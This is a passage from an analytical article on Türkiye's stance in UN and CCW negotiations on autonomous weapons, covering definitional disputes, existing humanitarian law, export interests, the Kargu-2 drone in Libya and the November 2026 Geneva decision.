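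The disagreement is about substance as well as timing, because the definition determines which weapons the rules would cover. China argued in 2023 that removing the word "lethal" confused two concepts. Other states consider the word misleading, since whether a weapon kills depends on how someone uses it. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, wants a broad definition so that rules can deal with increasing autonomy in general. Several states want to exclude automatic air and missile defences, which armed forces have used for decades. Türkiye would have a clear interest in that exemption because it is building the Steel Dome air defence network.

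Türkiye is right that a vague treaty would invite disputes over compliance. That is a good reason to define terms before signing one, but a weaker reason to avoid negotiations. Pakistan also prefers the CCW as the forum, but it wants a new protocol there and voted for the 2023 resolution.

### Is existing law enough?

Russia and the United States share Türkiye's view that existing law suffices, as ThePrint reported in March 2026. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the CCW's expert group, described the opposing view to Reuters. IHL places duties on states and individuals, not on machines, so critics see a gap in accountability when a machine chooses the target. If a drone picks the wrong one, the commander may not have intended the attack and the programmer may not have foreseen it.

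In the 2023 debate, Egypt's delegate argued that even if an algorithm could work out what is lawful, it could never determine what is ethical. Egypt wanted states to ban fully autonomous weapons and regulate other military uses of AI. Egypt's ethical objection would apply even to a weapon that followed every rule of IHL, so Türkiye's appeal to existing law does not answer it.

Human Rights Watch has argued for more specific rules. Its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) criticised the prohibitions in the group's draft for largely repeating existing law. It also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, citing algorithmic bias and the loss of human dignity. By September the organisation was more positive about the draft as a whole, and its *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the combination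 of prohibitions and regulations a valuable framework.

Critics can use Türkiye's own position to argue for a treaty. If IHL already forbids weapons without meaningful human control, a treaty banning them would require little new of Türkiye. Not all states interpret the law this way. According to the United Nations, one view among governments was that a focus on meaningful human control is not useful at all. A written rule would therefore make Türkiye's interpretation binding on every state that joined. The group's draft uses a looser phrase, "context appropriate human judgment and control", which may be easier for sceptics to accept.

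States have already suggested what such control would involve. In the Secretary-General's summary, the people responsible for a weapon should be able to:

- understand the system and the circumstances well enough to obey the law
- limit its tasks and types of target
- limit how long, how widely and on what scale it operates
- change its mission
- interrupt it or switch it off

Türkiye could adopt a list like this without waiting for a treaty, for example by making it a condition of SSB's contracts. SSB's request for the ALFA exercise had no explicit requirement of this kind. Such a requirement would be better evidence of human control than another statement in New York.

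### The interests of an arms exporter

Some critics suspect that commercial and military interests explain the abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) named Türkiye among the 15 abstainers and observed that many of them were investing heavily in military AI. Brazil's delegate had made a similar point in 2023 without naming any country, saying that states with ambitions to develop autonomous weapons would rather understand the possibilities before accepting limits.

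Türkiye has a commercial interest in how military AI is regulated. SSB sets yearly export targets, and unmanned systems are among the industry's best-known products. A ban on weapons that target people, or strict rules on autonomy, could close off part of the export market.

But the voting record does not prove this motive. France, Germany, Italy, South Korea and the United States export arms, and all five voted for the 2024 resolution. Fiji, which is not a major arms exporter, abstained. Türkiye also does not oppose every limit on the arms trade. On the day of its 2023 abstention, it voted for resolutions supporting the Arms Trade Treaty and the ban on anti-personnel mines, but abstained on the one about cluster munitions. In its 2024 working paper, it called on states to halt arms transfers to Israel where there were reasonable grounds to suspect their use in occupied Palestinian territory.

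This mixed record seems to reflect a wish to keep options open more than hostility to arms control. Türkiye can accept rules for weapons it has already given up, and it presses for limits on arms sales to Israel. It is more hesitant about rules for military AI, which its companies are still developing. Çetin's openly stated concern about access to dual-use technology is also an economic argument.

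### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known Turkish case relevant to these arguments comes from Libya, where in 2020 the government in Tripoli, with Turkish support, drove back the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the arms embargo, said in its final report of March 2021 that drones and lethal autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating fighters. The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, is a small drone that carries an explosive charge to its target. The panel added that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data connection to an operator.

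The panel did not establish that an autonomous weapon had killed anyone, although some news coverage reported that this had happened for the first time. It did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2, describe a particular attack in autonomous mode or explain who had chosen the targets. A weapon that needs no data link might be searching for a target by itself, or flying towards one that an operator selected before the link went down.

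STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, rejected the interpretation in an interview with Nikkei in June 2021, saying that the Kargu-2 could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. This leaves open whether the operator presses the button to approve a particular target or to launch the drone, which then finds a target alone. In the first case a person has made the decision, but in the second the Kargu-2 would be an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross definition.

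The case gives some support to both sides. Türkiye can fairly say that the dispute over definitions is more than a delaying tactic, since the same drone counts as autonomous or not depending on how it operates. IHL also applied to the attacks regardless of what the software did. But outsiders could not tell whether a person had exercised control, because nobody published the drone's settings or flight records. A treaty would help only if it required states to keep such records and let someone examine them. Libya also gives reason not to expect too much from binding rules, because the arms embargo there was binding and the panel judged it totally ineffective.

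### The Geneva decision of November 2026

Before the 2025 vote, 42 states said at the expert group's September session that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The group's task for 2026 was more limited. Under the United Nations' *Provisional agenda* (2026), it had to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature".

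On 21 November 2026 states meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. They made no firm commitment to restrict the weapons, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They also did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding.

CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the "watered-down agreement" to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. In *Killer robots*, Foulkes (2026) reports humanitarian groups' warning that military AI was advancing far faster than diplomacy.

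Türkiye's part in the decision is less clear. The CCW works by consensus, so Türkiye, as a party, could have blocked the agreement and evidently did not. The outcome also suits its stated preferences, since the work stays in the CCW and nobody has yet committed to a treaty. But the experts can hardly draft rules without deciding which weapons to cover, so Türkiye will have to say which definition it would accept and whether it includes drones like the Kargu-2.
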